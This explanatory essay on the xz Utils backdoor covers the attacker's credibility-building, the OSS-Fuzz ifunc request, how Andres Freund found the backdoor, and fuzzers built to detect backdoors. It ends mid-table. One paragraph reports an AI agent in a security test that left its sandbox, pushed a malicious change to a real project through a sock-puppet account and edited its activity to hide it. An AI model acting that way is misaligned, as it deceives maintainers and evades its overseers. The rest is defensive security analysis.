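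The pressure campaign came at a time when more people were taking an interest in xz. During the phase in which Collin began to accept Jia Tan's work, eight new people joined a mailing list that had 29 active users, and six of them wrote only in that phase. The project recorded 65 commits thanking contributors, compared with a previous yearly maximum of 49. To Collin, Kumar and Ens would have been two of several new names.

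The study is less convincing on some details. It dates Jia Tan's first release to December 2022, but Cox dates it to March 2023, gives its version number, and places it after a release by Collin in January. The study also suggests that Jia Tan may have replaced volunteers' translations with automatic ones, but Collin compared the translation files with those of the outside group that supplies them and found good reasons for the differences.

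*Wolves in the Repository* recommends tools that look for unusual patterns in how people contribute, but acknowledges that the signs in this case, such as rapidly growing expertise and a great deal of time spent, also describe a keen volunteer. Securelist points out that Jia Tan made the malicious commits outside the account's usual working hours, but a volunteer rushing to finish a release might do the same. Such tools might help maintainers decide whom to check more closely, but studying one attack in hindsight doesn't show how many honest people they would flag.

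The study also warns that language models could make it easier to build credibility in this way. In July 2026 an AI agent tried a much cruder version during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and was asked to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Instead, it went onto the open internet and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. The technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), describes how the agent used a second account to pose as another person endorsing the change. When someone publicly called the code malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI had deliberately allowed internet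 access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and cannot yet say whether the agent understood that the people were real. The maintainer had an easier decision than Collin did, because the agent had created its accounts for the purpose and kept up the attempt for only about a day and a half.

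## What did the requested change to OSS-Fuzz do, and would fuzzing have found the backdoor without it?

In July 2023, seven months before the first backdoored release, Jia Tan asked Google to build xz Utils for OSS-Fuzz without ifunc, the feature the backdoor later used to get into sshd. The build settings for xz on OSS-Fuzz suggest that the fuzzers would have tested a clean library even with ifunc turned on. The request therefore does not seem to explain why OSS-Fuzz missed the backdoor, although many people assumed after the attack that it did.

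### A new address for bug reports

Jia Tan submitted a first request to OSS-Fuzz on 20 March 2023, two days after the account's first release. Request 9960 replaced Collin's email address with Jia Tan's as the main contact for xz. According to Lins and colleagues, Collin approved it himself and confirmed that Jia Tan was an official co-maintainer. Later that year, Jia Tan became a contact for the Java version of xz in the same way.

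Jia Tan was publishing the releases by the time of the request, and an honest maintainer in that position might also have asked for the bug reports to be redirected, though LWN lists this among Jia Tan's hostile acts. *Integrating jul-to-slf4j into OSS-Fuzz*, a message to the developers of a Java logging library, describes the primary contact as the person who handles bug reports. This person must be an established committer with an email address tied to a Google account. Jia Tan, who used a Gmail address, met both conditions.

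Whatever the motive, the change could be useful to an attacker. It put Jia Tan on Google's list of contacts, which helped get the next request accepted. OSS-Fuzz keeps a report private for up to 90 days, so as a contact Jia Tan would be among the first to learn of any unfixed memory error in liblzma, and of any crash that the backdoor itself might cause.

### Turning off ifunc

On 22 June 2023, the Hans Jansen account supplied the patches that added ifunc to liblzma. On 7 July, Jia Tan opened request 10667, "xz: Disable ifunc to fix Issue 60259". The change made OSS-Fuzz run xz's `configure` script with `--disable-ifunc`. The stated reason was that ifunc is incompatible with AddressSanitizer, the tool that detects memory errors during fuzzing.

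The reason given for the request was essentially true. AddressSanitizer keeps a record of which memory the program may use, and the checks it inserts into the code read that record. The loader calls an ifunc resolver very early, possibly before AddressSanitizer has set up the record. If it does, a check inside the resolver tries to read the missing record, and the program crashes before processing any input. Lins and colleagues, who are otherwise suspicious of the request, also accept that compatibility problems prevented OSS-Fuzz from fuzzing xz with ifunc.

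Developers with no link to the attack had similar trouble. In *workaround USE=pgo build failure* (2024), Gentoo's Sam James dealt with an xz build that failed when the compiler added code to measure how often each part of the program runs, and solved it by exempting the two checksum resolvers from the added code. James later wrote on a developers' mailing list that ifunc is very difficult to use safely, and cited a compiler bug report as a "legitimate (no evil)" example of a mistake the compiler had not warned about.

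His repair suggests that Jia Tan's reason was too sweeping. Someone could probably have kept ifunc in the fuzzing build by exempting the resolvers from AddressSanitizer's checks, but turning off the whole feature was simpler and reduced the testing only slightly. Bachmeyer (2024) points out in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, posted to the security mailing list where Freund had disclosed the backdoor, that xz's developers kept their older method of choosing a checksum function as a fallback when they added ifunc. The older method stores the function's address in an ordinary variable. OSS-Fuzz could therefore go on testing the decompressor and the checksums, and lost only the ifunc code that chose the checksum function.

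The request turned off a feature of xz and left OSS-Fuzz's own checks running, so Lins and colleagues use misleading wording when they write that it "disabled checks" to help the backdoor escape detection later. If Jia Tan described the incompatibility accurately, AddressSanitizer could not have tested xz properly without a change of this kind.

### How Google approved it

OSS-Fuzz's repository has a program that automatically labels some requests "ready to merge". According to Lins and colleagues, it checks whether the sender has contributed to the project before and is one of its listed contacts. Jia Tan met both conditions, the second because of the March change. The request got the label and was quickly approved.

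Jonathan Metzman, a security engineer at Google, commented on the request after the backdoor became public. According to Lins and colleagues, he said that the request was approved automatically because OSS-Fuzz recognised Jia Tan as a maintainer of xz, and that developers alone decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests. People who discussed his comment online also understood him to mean that OSS-Fuzz would not have found the backdoor even without the change.

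The label depended on who sent a request, not on what the request would change. Google kept using it after the attack. Its *Pull requests* page shows the label on open requests from May and June 2024, including one that updates a project's contact. A closer reading would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, because a reviewer would have seen one added build option, a real technical problem that it solved, and a maintainer entitled to make the choice.

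### The same build with ifunc left on

Even if Jia Tan had never sent the July request and the fuzzers had somehow run with ifunc, OSS-Fuzz could have found the backdoor only if it had built a copy of liblzma that contained it. An older set of xz's OSS-Fuzz settings, with a 2018 copyright line and no `--disable-ifunc` option, shows what an OSS-Fuzz build of liblzma looked like, though some details may have changed by 2024.

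Google's (2018) OSS-Fuzz Dockerfile fetched xz with `git clone` from the project's own repository. The build script then ran `autogen.sh`, which generates a new `configure` script from the repository's contents. The hidden scripts could start only from the altered macro in the release tarballs, so building from the repository would have been enough to keep the backdoor out. Nothing suggests that OSS-Fuzz had switched to tarballs by 2024, and switching would have defeated the purpose of testing each day's changes.

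OSS-Fuzz's choice of compiler would also have kept the backdoor out of the build. The attacker's script, which Freund attached to his disclosure, exited unless the compiler command was `gcc`. OSS-Fuzz builds C programs with Clang because the fuzzer and the sanitizers it relies on belong to the same LLVM project. A comment in QEMU's build script for OSS-Fuzz mentions Clang 11, and OpenSSF's *Fuzz introspector* (2026), a May 2026 coverage report on xz's fuzzers, lists a header file from Clang 22.

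The attacker's script also required a Debian or RPM package build, but OSS-Fuzz ran `configure` directly. The script accepted only builds that produced a shared library, and under the older settings OSS-Fuzz built liblzma only as a static library, which the linker copies into each test program.

The build therefore failed to meet four of the attack's conditions besides the one about ifunc, and missing any one of the four was enough to keep the backdoor out of liblzma. The evidence is strongest for the compiler, since sources from before and after the attack list Clang. It is weakest for the use of a static library, because that comes from older settings that could have changed by 2024.

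One part of the backdoor probably did reach the fuzzers. Google's build script gave the fuzzer every file in xz's test directory whose name ended in `.xz` as a seed input, and the first hidden script was in one such file, `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`. If the build script still did this in February 2024, OSS-Fuzz repeatedly mutated the attacker's file to create new test inputs. The fuzzer would still have detected nothing wrong, because it only used liblzma to decompress the file. liblzma would have unpacked the word "Hello", reached the damaged section and returned an error, as it should with a corrupt file.

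### What a backdoored fuzzing build might have caught

If Google had built xz for OSS-Fuzz the way Debian did, from the tarball with gcc as part of a package build, and had left ifunc on, the fuzzers would have loaded a library containing the backdoor.

The fuzzing harnesses would not have started a login server. OpenSSF's 2026 report covers four harnesses. Three pass data to liblzma's decompression functions, and one passes data to its compression functions. All the source files the report lists come from xz or the compiler's own headers. The older settings did not build the compression code. The hidden code would have started in each of these test programs, then stopped because the program was not `/usr/sbin/sshd`.

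More thorough testing of the same kind would not have helped either. OpenSSF's report suggests eight more functions for new harnesses to target, which would let harnesses reach 236 of 421 functions, or 56 percent. That could well turn up more bugs in xz. But all eight functions compress or decompress data, and a harness that called them would still run outside sshd, the only program in which the backdoor activated.

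It would have been odd for a compression project to write a harness that ran sshd, and the fuzzer would still have had to pass the backdoor's signature check. The techniques that let a fuzzer find a fixed password don't let it forge an Ed448 signature. Even if someone had given the fuzzer a valid login from the attacker, sshd would have run the attacker's command and carried on. OSS-Fuzz would not have flagged a command that ran successfully, because it reports crashes, memory leaks and undefined behaviour, according to Apache's guide to the service.

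A fuzzer's best chance of finding the backdoor would have been through bugs in the attacker's code. The hidden code in 5.6.0 made assumptions about how programs arrange their stack, the memory that holds a function's temporary data. Freund attributed the Valgrind errors, and crashes in some configurations, to programs that arranged it differently. AddressSanitizer also rearranges the stack by putting gaps between variables to catch overruns, so a fuzzing build containing the backdoor might have crashed on start-up, before the first input.

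Unless the program crashed, AddressSanitizer would probably have missed the faulty writes that Valgrind reported, because it relies on checks that the compiler adds to source code, and the attacker had supplied the hidden code already compiled. The trace in Red Hat's bug report shows that the writes landed on the stack, 136 bytes beyond the part in use. Valgrind counted 112 of them from a single place in the code, and the program still finished normally.

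If a fuzzer had crashed, OSS-Fuzz would have sent the report to Jia Tan's address. A crash on start-up, in a library that had just gained ifunc, would have looked like a compatibility problem, and Jia Tan could have offered a harmless explanation, as happened with the Valgrind errors. In that case, the March change would have protected the attack more than the July change.

Fuzzing also had only 35 days to find the backdoor, from 23 February 2024, when the two test files entered the repository, to 29 March, when Freund published his findings. The July request could not have hidden the backdoor from OSS-Fuzz in the seven months before the files were added, because xz did not contain it yet.

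Since the attack, the project has extended its fuzzing with *CIFuzz*, a file by James and Collin that runs xz's fuzzers with three sanitizers whenever someone changes the repository's main branch. This should catch honest mistakes sooner, but it still does not test the release tarball.

### Did the attack need ifunc?

If OSS-Fuzz would have missed the backdoor anyway, the July request mattered mainly for ifunc's place in xz. How much it mattered then depends on whether the attacker needed ifunc. The essay *GNU IFUNC is the real culprit behind CVE-2024-3094* blames the feature (CVE-2024-3094 is the backdoor's entry in the public list of vulnerabilities). Its author later offered $500 to anyone who could carry out the same attack without ifunc.

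Ifunc gave the attacker good timing, because the resolvers ran while sshd's table of function addresses was still writable. But other developers replied that the attacker had already won once the malicious code was in a library that sshd loads. Bachmeyer doubted that ifunc was necessary and suggested that the attacker might have used a constructor instead, which is a function that the loader runs automatically when it loads a library. Constructors run after the loader has locked sshd's table. But sshd starts with full administrator rights, and code inside a program can normally ask the kernel to make a locked part of that program's memory writable again. An attacker could also have waited for another program with administrator rights to load liblzma, then used that program to alter sshd on the disk. Both methods would leave more for an investigator to notice, such as an unusual request to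 the kernel or a changed file.

Bachmeyer also defends ifunc as a security feature. A program that chooses between versions of a function while running has to store the address of the version it chose. If that address is in ordinary writable memory, an attacker who exploits a memory bug could replace it with one of their own. Ifunc lets the loader put the address in the table that becomes read-only before the program handles any input.

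He also notes that the resolvers ran too early for the attacker's purpose, which is why the hidden code also needed the audit hook. Ifunc was therefore convenient for this attack but not ideal. Banning it would probably have forced the attacker to use a more conspicuous design, but would not have prevented a backdoor in liblzma.

### Why Jia Tan asked

Lins and colleagues interpret the request as an attempt at concealment. But the attacker's script skipped any build that used Clang or was not a package build, so it would have avoided OSS-Fuzz without `--disable-ifunc`. The script may not have existed in July 2023, however. An attacker still designing the backdoor could have wanted to keep automated tests away from ifunc as a precaution, without knowing that other conditions would later exclude OSS-Fuzz.

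Bachmeyer suspected a more elaborate plan, in which ifunc served as a covert flag for which builds should get the backdoor. Ifunc's awkwardness gave Jia Tan an innocent-looking reason to have Google turn it off, and the attacker's script skipped builds without it. On this theory, the attacker wanted ifunc in xz partly to be able to ask OSS-Fuzz to disable it. Hank Leininger, who was searching other Linux packages for similar backdoors, replied that he liked "this conspiracy theory". Bachmeyer also half-suspected that the fast checksum code was itself a pretext, added so that liblzma would have two versions to choose between. He thought the older checksum was probably fast enough already, but said he had not measured it.

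The simpler explanation for the script's ifunc check is that the attacker hooked into the ifunc resolvers, which a build without ifunc lacks, though the covert-flag theory also fits the facts. As a flag, ifunc would have been redundant, because the check for Clang already identified OSS-Fuzz's builds, and risky, because anyone could disable it for unrelated reasons. Fedora's packagers disabled ifunc on 4 March 2024, according to the changelog of Fedora's *xz-5.6.0-3.fc41* (2024), and unknowingly removed the backdoor.

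Russ Cox is more cautious in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. He thinks the request may well have been innocuous on its own, but also calls it groundwork for using ifunc later. The change stopped the fuzzers from failing, so nobody had a pressing reason to reconsider ifunc. If the failures had continued, Collin might have decided that a slightly faster checksum was not worth the trouble and removed ifunc, and the attacker would have lost the planned way into sshd.

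This explanation needs the fewest assumptions. It fits the fact that the incompatibility was real, and under it the attacker had a motive whether or not OSS-Fuzz could have found the backdoor. If it is correct, the request is nearly impossible to tell from honest maintenance, because a maintainer who wanted both a faster checksum and working fuzzers would have sent the same one-line change. Suspicion rests mainly on the Hans Jansen account rather than on the request itself, because that account supplied the ifunc patches and later pressed Debian to adopt the backdoored release.

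## How was the backdoor found, and how much was luck?

Andres Freund found the backdoor while checking whether a change to PostgreSQL, the database he helps develop, had made it slightly slower. He said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that his logins did take half a second too long, but that he measured the delay only after something else had made him suspicious. In many retellings, the delay is what first made him suspicious.

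### A noisy benchmark

Freund gave a fuller account on Oxide and Friends (2024), a podcast for software engineers, ten days after his disclosure. He and his colleagues were reworking how PostgreSQL reads data from disk. One colleague's patch made disk reads faster but could add a little work when the data was already in memory. They wanted to measure this slowdown, which was only 1 to 2 percent by the time Freund ran his benchmarks.

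A difference that small is hard to see if other programs use the processor during the test. Freund had no graphical desktop running and had turned off turbo boost, a feature that briefly runs an Intel processor above its normal speed and makes timings less predictable. The results still varied more than he liked. He opened `top`, which lists the busiest programs, and saw that sshd processes occasionally used a lot of processor time for about half a second.

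The machine was reachable from the internet, where automated scanners constantly try to log in to any system they find. Freund saw no more attempts than usual, and sshd should have rejected them almost immediately because the usernames were wrong. He ran a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time. Much of the time went to liblzma, although sshd had nothing to compress, and the profiler mostly couldn't match that time to a named function. He then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from a few weeks earlier, according to a comment he posted under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) on the day of the disclosure.

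That complaint dated from around 27 February, the day after Debian added version 5.6.0 to unstable, its development version. Freund's automated PostgreSQL tests had begun to fail under Valgrind. He looked into it but couldn't work out the disguised build code before a trip, so he suppressed the warning and hoped the next version would fix it. When he later reread the Valgrind reports, he thought they had contained enough for him to find the backdoor the first time.

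### Switching the backdoor on and off

Freund next tried to reproduce the slowness by starting sshd from a terminal, and it disappeared, because the backdoor stayed inactive when the `TERM` variable was set. After he had worked out some of these conditions, he could turn the backdoor on and off at will. Freund published two comparisons:

| Test | Backdoor absent or inactive | Backdoor active |
|---|---|---|
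| Failed login with a non-existent username | 0.299 seconds | 0.807 seconds |
| `sshd -h`, which prints a help message and exits | about 0.01 seconds | about 0.5 seconds |

In the login test, the program requesting the login used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the delay came from the server. The second test was more useful because it needed no network connection or login, and both runs used the same files on disk. Only the environment variable for the terminal type differed, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason why setting it would make a help message appear 50 times faster.

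Freund's usual tools worked badly on the hidden code. His debugger failed to show which function had called which, and the backdoor sometimes detected the debugger. An ordinary profiler samples a program at intervals, which was too coarse to show the path through the code. He therefore used Intel Processor Trace, which makes the processor record the branches a program takes while slowing the program only slightly.

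Andres Freund recorded sshd with the backdoor active and inactive, looked for the point where the two runs diverged, and set breakpoints just before it. The extra work began in `_get_cpuid`, before sshd had reached its main function. Looking up the processor's features should take almost no time, but this function ran far more instructions than that task needs. A later trace of a public-key login showed sshd entering liblzma when it should have been verifying an RSA signature.

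The attacker had added the start-up conditions to frustrate investigators. Once Freund knew the conditions, he could use them to make a controlled comparison between two runs of the same program that differed only in whether the backdoor was active.

### From Debian's package to the tarball

Freund still didn't know where the code came from. When he built liblzma himself, the problem went away, because he had downloaded the archive that GitHub generates from the repository. Debian's package source contained the malicious code, so he suspected that Debian's package maintainer had added it or that someone had broken into a Debian system.

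The backdoor also appeared in some of his rebuilds of the package but not others, partly because the attacker's changes to the Makefile failed if too many build steps ran at once. But he noticed that the build compiled the same file more than once, with different results, and that one object file had grown by about 50 kilobytes. He ran `make -n`, which lists a build's commands without executing them, and saw the additional steps. He was already writing a report for Debian when he found the same code in the tarballs from the xz project.

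A researcher would normally report such a problem to the project's security contact, but for xz that was Jia Tan. On 28 March Freund instead wrote privately to Debian and to a mailing list for Linux distributions. He published his findings the next day, a few days after he first became suspicious. He gave the distributions this time to prepare their updates because he didn't yet know that the backdoor required a private key, and he feared that anyone who read his post might work out how to use it.

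### Why the hidden code was slow

The delay came mainly from how the attacker disguised function names. When sshd started, the hidden code had to search the symbol tables, the lists of function names in memory, for names it did not store as readable text.

A reverse engineer replying to Freund on the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) found that the code recognized names with a deterministic finite automaton, a table of states and rules for moving between them. The code starts in one state and reads a name one character at a time, using each character to determine the next state. If it finishes in a state that stands for a wanted name, it returns that name's number.

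On Oxide and Friends, Freund said that the code spent quite a few processor cycles on each character of every symbol name in the libraries sshd had loaded. His measurements fit that explanation, because the processor was almost always executing instructions and rarely waiting for data from memory.

Zdrnja (2024), in *The amazingly scary xz sshd backdoor*, disagrees, arguing from his analysis of the code that such lookups are fast and should not cause the delay. One lookup may well be fast, but the total time also depends on how many there are, and he gave no timings. Freund measured sshd and traced the slow step to the reading of the symbol tables. He is a less authoritative source on why that step was so slow, because he learned how the name matching worked from other people's analyses.

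### Does concealment always leave traces?

A program that hides something has to do extra work, such as disguising names, checking its surroundings or waiting for a particular moment. This work takes time or memory, or makes the program behave irregularly, so someone who measures carefully enough may notice it. The xz backdoor supports this argument well. The disguised names added half a second, the start-up conditions made sshd run at two different speeds, and the hidden code's assumptions about memory caused the Valgrind errors.

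Freund came to think that even defences an attacker can get around are useful because getting around them makes the attack easier to notice. Before the attack, he had doubted whether locking a program's table of function addresses at start-up was worth the overhead for short-running programs. But the lock made the backdoor much more complicated by forcing the attacker to act while the loader was still preparing sshd, when the hidden code couldn't easily call ordinary library functions.

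Some kinds of concealment do not slow a program while it runs. Bryan Cantrill, a host of Oxide and Friends, suggested that hiding the attack from readers of an open repository might have contributed to the slowness, but Freund replied that the tricks used during the build had no effect on sshd's speed.

The main reply to the argument is that the half-second delay came from one implementation. Freund thought the attacker could have done only the minimum at start-up, in perhaps tens of milliseconds, and left the other lookups until someone connected. He said that if the code had been less disguised, the delay might have been a few hundred microseconds, and he probably wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. He suspected that less experienced people had overused techniques that others had built for them. An LWN reader suggested that the attacker could also have saved time by disabling the backdoor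 for about 90 percent of connections.

Some of these time savings would have made the code easier to recognise. Anyone who inspected the library would have seen plain function names, but few people inspect a compression library without a reason, and the delay gave Freund one. Concealment may always have some side effect, but it helps a defender only if it is larger than the system's normal variation. Half a second was large enough on an idle machine, but a few hundred microseconds would probably have been lost in the ordinary variation between logins.

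### Chance and method

Freund said in his comment on the day of the disclosure that the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences". He later described several of them:

- He happened to be measuring performance. Before other PostgreSQL releases he had often spent this period reviewing and polishing code.
- His workstation had a server processor with fairly slow individual cores, and turbo boost was off. On a modern laptop the bursts of activity would have been shorter, and an open web browser could have hidden them.
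- He had disabled password logins. Otherwise he might have assumed that sshd was using the processor to check passwords.
- His system still had version 5.6.0. Debian adopted 5.6.1, which removed the function names and the Valgrind errors, the day before his private report. He wasn't sure he would have worked out the problem with that version.
- He had seen the Valgrind errors, and without them he might not have pursued the matter.

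The scanners helped too, since each failed login made sshd run the slow code again without Freund having to do anything.

Freund's method also mattered, and some of what looks like luck came from it. He had turned off turbo boost and kept the machine idle because he wanted reliable measurements. He knew that an idle machine should use almost no processor time and that sshd should reject a wrong username quickly. When the machine didn't behave that way, he kept looking for the cause even though it had little to do with PostgreSQL. "I don't like not understanding what's going on," he said on the podcast, though he admitted that he had stopped and restarted the investigation a couple of times. Red Hat's developers had also investigated an anomaly, but the maintainer had given them an explanation that seemed to fit.

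Freund wavered on how long the backdoor would have survived if he hadn't found it. He doubted that it would have lasted for years, and thought someone would most likely have discovered it while investigating a break-in, after the attacker had begun to use it. But he wasn't sure anyone would have found it soon if a later version had cut the delay to a few milliseconds.

### How far it had spread

By 29 March the backdoored releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records that 5.6.0 entered Debian unstable on 26 February and Debian testing, the next stage towards a stable release, on 5 March. Fedora had shipped the backdoor in Rawhide, its development version, and in the Fedora 40 beta. LWN reports that it also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously instead of in numbered releases. On 28 March, the day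 of Freund's private report, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1.

Debian went back to version 5.4.5 the same day, and on 30 March it stopped building packages so it could reinstall its build machines. Early on, LWN judged that developers had apparently caught the backdoor before anyone could exploit it, though it was too soon to be certain.

An unrelated change to systemd would have blocked the attack's route into sshd. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd load compression libraries only when it needed them, with the stated aim of shrinking the system image used at start-up. systemd's developers merged the change on 5 March. As a reader on LWN explained, libsystemd would then have loaded liblzma only to read compressed logs, which sshd never does, so the backdoor would not have entered sshd's memory.

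According to another LWN reader, the change had not yet appeared in a systemd release by 30 March, so distributions still using an older systemd would have remained exposed. A poster on Fedora's development mailing list (2024) agreed that the change would have stopped this backdoor, but objected that it would make it harder for developers to tell which programs might load liblzma.

Lennart Poettering, a systemd developer, warned that sshd could also load liblzma through libselinux, a library for Linux's access controls. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found that libselinux did not load liblzma on any of them. He added that libselinux can get into sshd through login modules. Those modules would have loaded too late for this backdoor, he said, but an attacker could have designed a different backdoor.

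Freund believed that the attacker had noticed the planned change and hurried out a backdoor that was still too slow. The dates leave some doubt, because 5.6.0 appeared five days before the formal proposal. But the attacker could have seen the idea earlier, since systemd's developers had mentioned it twice in late January. If Freund is right, routine work to reduce dependencies helped expose the backdoor before that work had closed the route into sshd.

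### The backdoors nobody found

A reader on LWN argued that planting a backdoor in open-source software is risky for the attacker because one curious person can expose the whole operation. Freund did that, but a single discovery cannot show how often backdoors are exposed this way. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft who appeared with Freund on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, asked how many similar attacks had gone undetected. The expected number of discoveries is one whether there was a single attack that was certain to be found or 20 attacks that each had a 5 percent chance.

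Known backdoors are also likely to be unusually easy to notice. Suppose attackers plant 50 clumsy backdoors and 50 careful ones, and people discover 20 of the clumsy ones by accident but only one of the careful ones. Those people might conclude that backdoors are usually easy to find, even though 79 would remain undiscovered, 49 of them careful. These numbers are invented, but the same bias arises whenever clumsy backdoors are easier to find.

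Freund thought that whoever was behind Jia Tan had probably tried to gain control of other projects too. They might have abandoned those attempts once they had access to xz, and he doubted that anyone could identify the attempts now, since pushy strangers are common in open source. He had some hope, because developers had caught some other attempted backdoors earlier and few projects offer access to as many machines as xz. He estimated that sshd depended on about ten projects, few enough for people to examine each one instead of relying on someone to notice another slow login.

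## Can fuzzing be redesigned to detect backdoors?

Two research fuzzers, ROSA and Lily, can detect some backdoors. Both generate inputs in the usual way but check for unexpected requests to the operating system rather than crashes. In their developers' experiments, ROSA found all 17 backdoors in a benchmark and Lily found all 13 it was tested on, though not in every run. Both would probably have missed the one in xz Utils, mainly because no fuzzer can forge the signature that activated it.

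### An oracle without right answers

A fuzzer that detects only crashes will execute a well-written backdoor without reporting it, as in the `kestrel7` example. To detect the backdoor, it needs some rule for correct behaviour, but nobody can write down the right answer for each of millions of generated inputs.

A metamorphic oracle avoids this problem by comparing two runs. The tester specifies how the results for related inputs should relate, and any pair that breaks this relation suggests a fault. For example, a tester can check that a calculator gives the same sine for 20° and 160° without knowing the correct value. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, such oracles have found complex logic errors in compilers and database systems.

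ROSA uses the relation that similar inputs should have similar effects outside the program. It observes those effects through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. A program needs the kernel to do any of these things, so a backdoor that runs a command or reads a protected file has to make system calls.

### The password `let_me_in`

The paper's worked example is sudo, a Unix command that lets permitted users run a program as somebody else, often the administrator, after they type their password. Suppose an attacker adds a second check to the function that verifies the password. In simplified form:

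```c
int result = check_password(password);     // the genuine check
if (strcmp(password, "let_me_in") == 0)    // the backdoor
    result = SUCCESS;
return result;
```

The fuzzer first has to find the password. `strcmp` compares two pieces of text, and the program then branches only on whether they match, so a near miss like `let_me_ix` gets the fuzzer no further than `aaa`. Guessing all nine characters at once would mean searching 256⁹ possibilities, about 4.7 × 10²¹.

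AFL++, the fuzzer inside ROSA, can split the comparison with `let_me_in` into single characters. An input that starts with `l` then reaches new code, so the fuzzer saves it and starts work on the second character. Finding all nine characters would take at most 2,304 tries (9 × 256) if the fuzzer changed only the right byte each time, but a real fuzzer needs more because it also changes other bytes. AFL++ can also copy the expected value into the input. When sudo compares `aaa` from the input with `let_me_in`, the fuzzer replaces `aaa` with `let_me_in` and has the password in one step.

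ROSA must then recognise that this password is special. In a first phase, which lasts a minute, it fuzzes sudo and stores a set of representative inputs. For each one it records which branches of the code ran and which types of system call they made. In the second phase it fuzzes for hours. For every new input, it looks up the stored input with the most similar branches and compares the system calls of the two. Kokkonis and colleagues work through four inputs in their conference slides (`\n` stands for a new line):

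| Input | Branches | Closest stored input | System calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `aaa` | 1 | – | read, write | Stored in phase 1 |
| B: `a\na` | 1, 3 | – | read, write | Stored in phase 1 |
| C: `\n\na` | 3 | B | read, write | Same as B, so safe |
| D: `let_me_in\na` | 1, 3, 4 | B | read, write, clone, execve | Differs from B, so suspicious |

Input D differs from B in one branch and from A in two, so ROSA compares D with B. For B, sudo only read the password and printed an error message. For D, it also called `clone` and `execve`, which create a new process and run a program in it. ROSA reports any such difference.

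Comparing branches is necessary because sudo has too many kinds of legitimate input to list. Users, commands and options combine in many ways, and each combination can lead to different system calls. Two inputs that take nearly the same path through the code are probably of the same kind.

That is only a guess, so a person has to check each report by running the program on both inputs under a tool that prints its system calls. For a real backdoor in the file server ProFTPD, the trace showed the server taking administrator rights and starting a command shell after a `HELP` command with an odd word. Each check took the researchers about two minutes.

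If the first phase is too short, ROSA misses some ordinary behaviour and later reports it as suspicious. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor by chance and store that input as normal. This happened in about 6 percent of the runs, but ROSA still found the backdoor in all of them because it flagged other inputs that triggered it.

### Seventeen backdoors

A backdoor detector is hard to test because few real backdoors are available. Kokkonis and colleagues started with 15 reports. They could not obtain samples for four or get two others to run on an ordinary PC, found one harmless, and left out xz because of its signature check. The remaining seven went into Rosarum, a public benchmark. Four came from router firmware and three from attacks on the open-source projects PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The benchmark also has ten synthetic backdoors: the sudo example and nine that a researcher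 outside the ROSA project planted in widely used programs. ROSA's developers then searched for the nine without knowing how they worked.

ROSA ran ten times on each backdoor, for eight hours at a time. It detected the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs, after about an hour and a half on average. Detection times ranged from 89 seconds for a Linksys router to more than five hours for the audio library libsndfile.

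There were 180 runs instead of 170 because one backdoor, in a Belkin router, was tested with two sets of seed inputs, for ten runs each. None of the runs with standard web server seeds found it, but seven of the ten with seeds that contained little except a web address did. The claim that ROSA found all 17 backdoors depends on the second set. An investigator with no idea where the backdoor was might not have tried those seeds, though a web address is a natural place to hide a trigger.

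In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced the trigger. Whenever the fuzzer did produce it, ROSA reported the backdoor. The new oracle therefore worked on this benchmark, and the remaining difficulty was fuzzing's long-standing problem of reaching the right code.

The analyst had to check an average of seven inputs per run. The figure was one for sudo and 26 for the database SQLite. Without ROSA's oracle, the analyst would have had to check every input the fuzzer saved, which was between 167 and about 12,100.

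Of four older backdoor detectors considered for comparison, only Stringer could still be obtained and run. It searches the binary, without running it, for fixed strings that might be part of a trigger. Stringer found 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check, each of which requires some reverse engineering. But it was about 1,900 times faster than ROSA. It found the libsndfile backdoor in five seconds, with eight strings to check, whereas ROSA missed it in three of ten runs. Anyone vetting a program could reasonably try both.

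Marcozzi, Kokkonis and Zacchiroli, in *Finding backdoors with fuzzing*, observe that almost nobody looks for backdoors by hand because the work is tedious. A tool that reduces this work to 15 minutes of checking is useful even if it misses some backdoors.

### Lily and the previous version

ROSA suits someone who can spend a day examining a router before installing thousands of them, but it is less suited to open-source projects. Many projects use continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds and tests the program after each change. Fuzzing in CI typically runs for ten minutes, and a false alarm can hold up everyone's work. *Bringing automatic detection of backdoors to the CI pipeline* (Marcozzi and Kokkonis) identifies ROSA's false alarms and long running time as the obstacles to using it in CI.

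The group's second tool, Lily, exploits the fact that a project usually has an earlier version to compare with. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe two conditions that an input must meet before Lily reports it:

1. The new version responds with a combination of system calls that it produces for none of the inputs saved from earlier fuzzing.
2. The old version does not respond to the same input with that combination.

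The second condition filters out unusual behaviour that was already present in the previous version. *Bringing Automatic Detection of Backdoors to the CI Pipeline* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) gives the example of a request to PHP's web server that declares an enormous length. The server refuses it, making different system calls than it would for an ordinary request. A tool that looked at only one version would raise an alarm. Lily sends the request to the previous version, gets the same refusal and discards the input.

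The first condition removes behaviour that is new but general. If an update makes the server write a log entry for every request, the extra system calls also appear when Lily runs the saved inputs on the new version, so they count as normal.

To test Lily, Kokkonis and colleagues used the 13 open-source programs in Rosarum. They took 432 harmless commits from the programs' histories and 50 harmless updates between versions that Debian or Ubuntu had shipped. They then made 13 commits and 50 releases with a backdoor. Lily had 20 runs of ten minutes on each. It detected the backdoor in 90 percent of the runs on commits and 83 percent of those on releases, and it caught every backdoored version at least once. The harmless changes show how much each condition contributes:

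| Condition for an alarm | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
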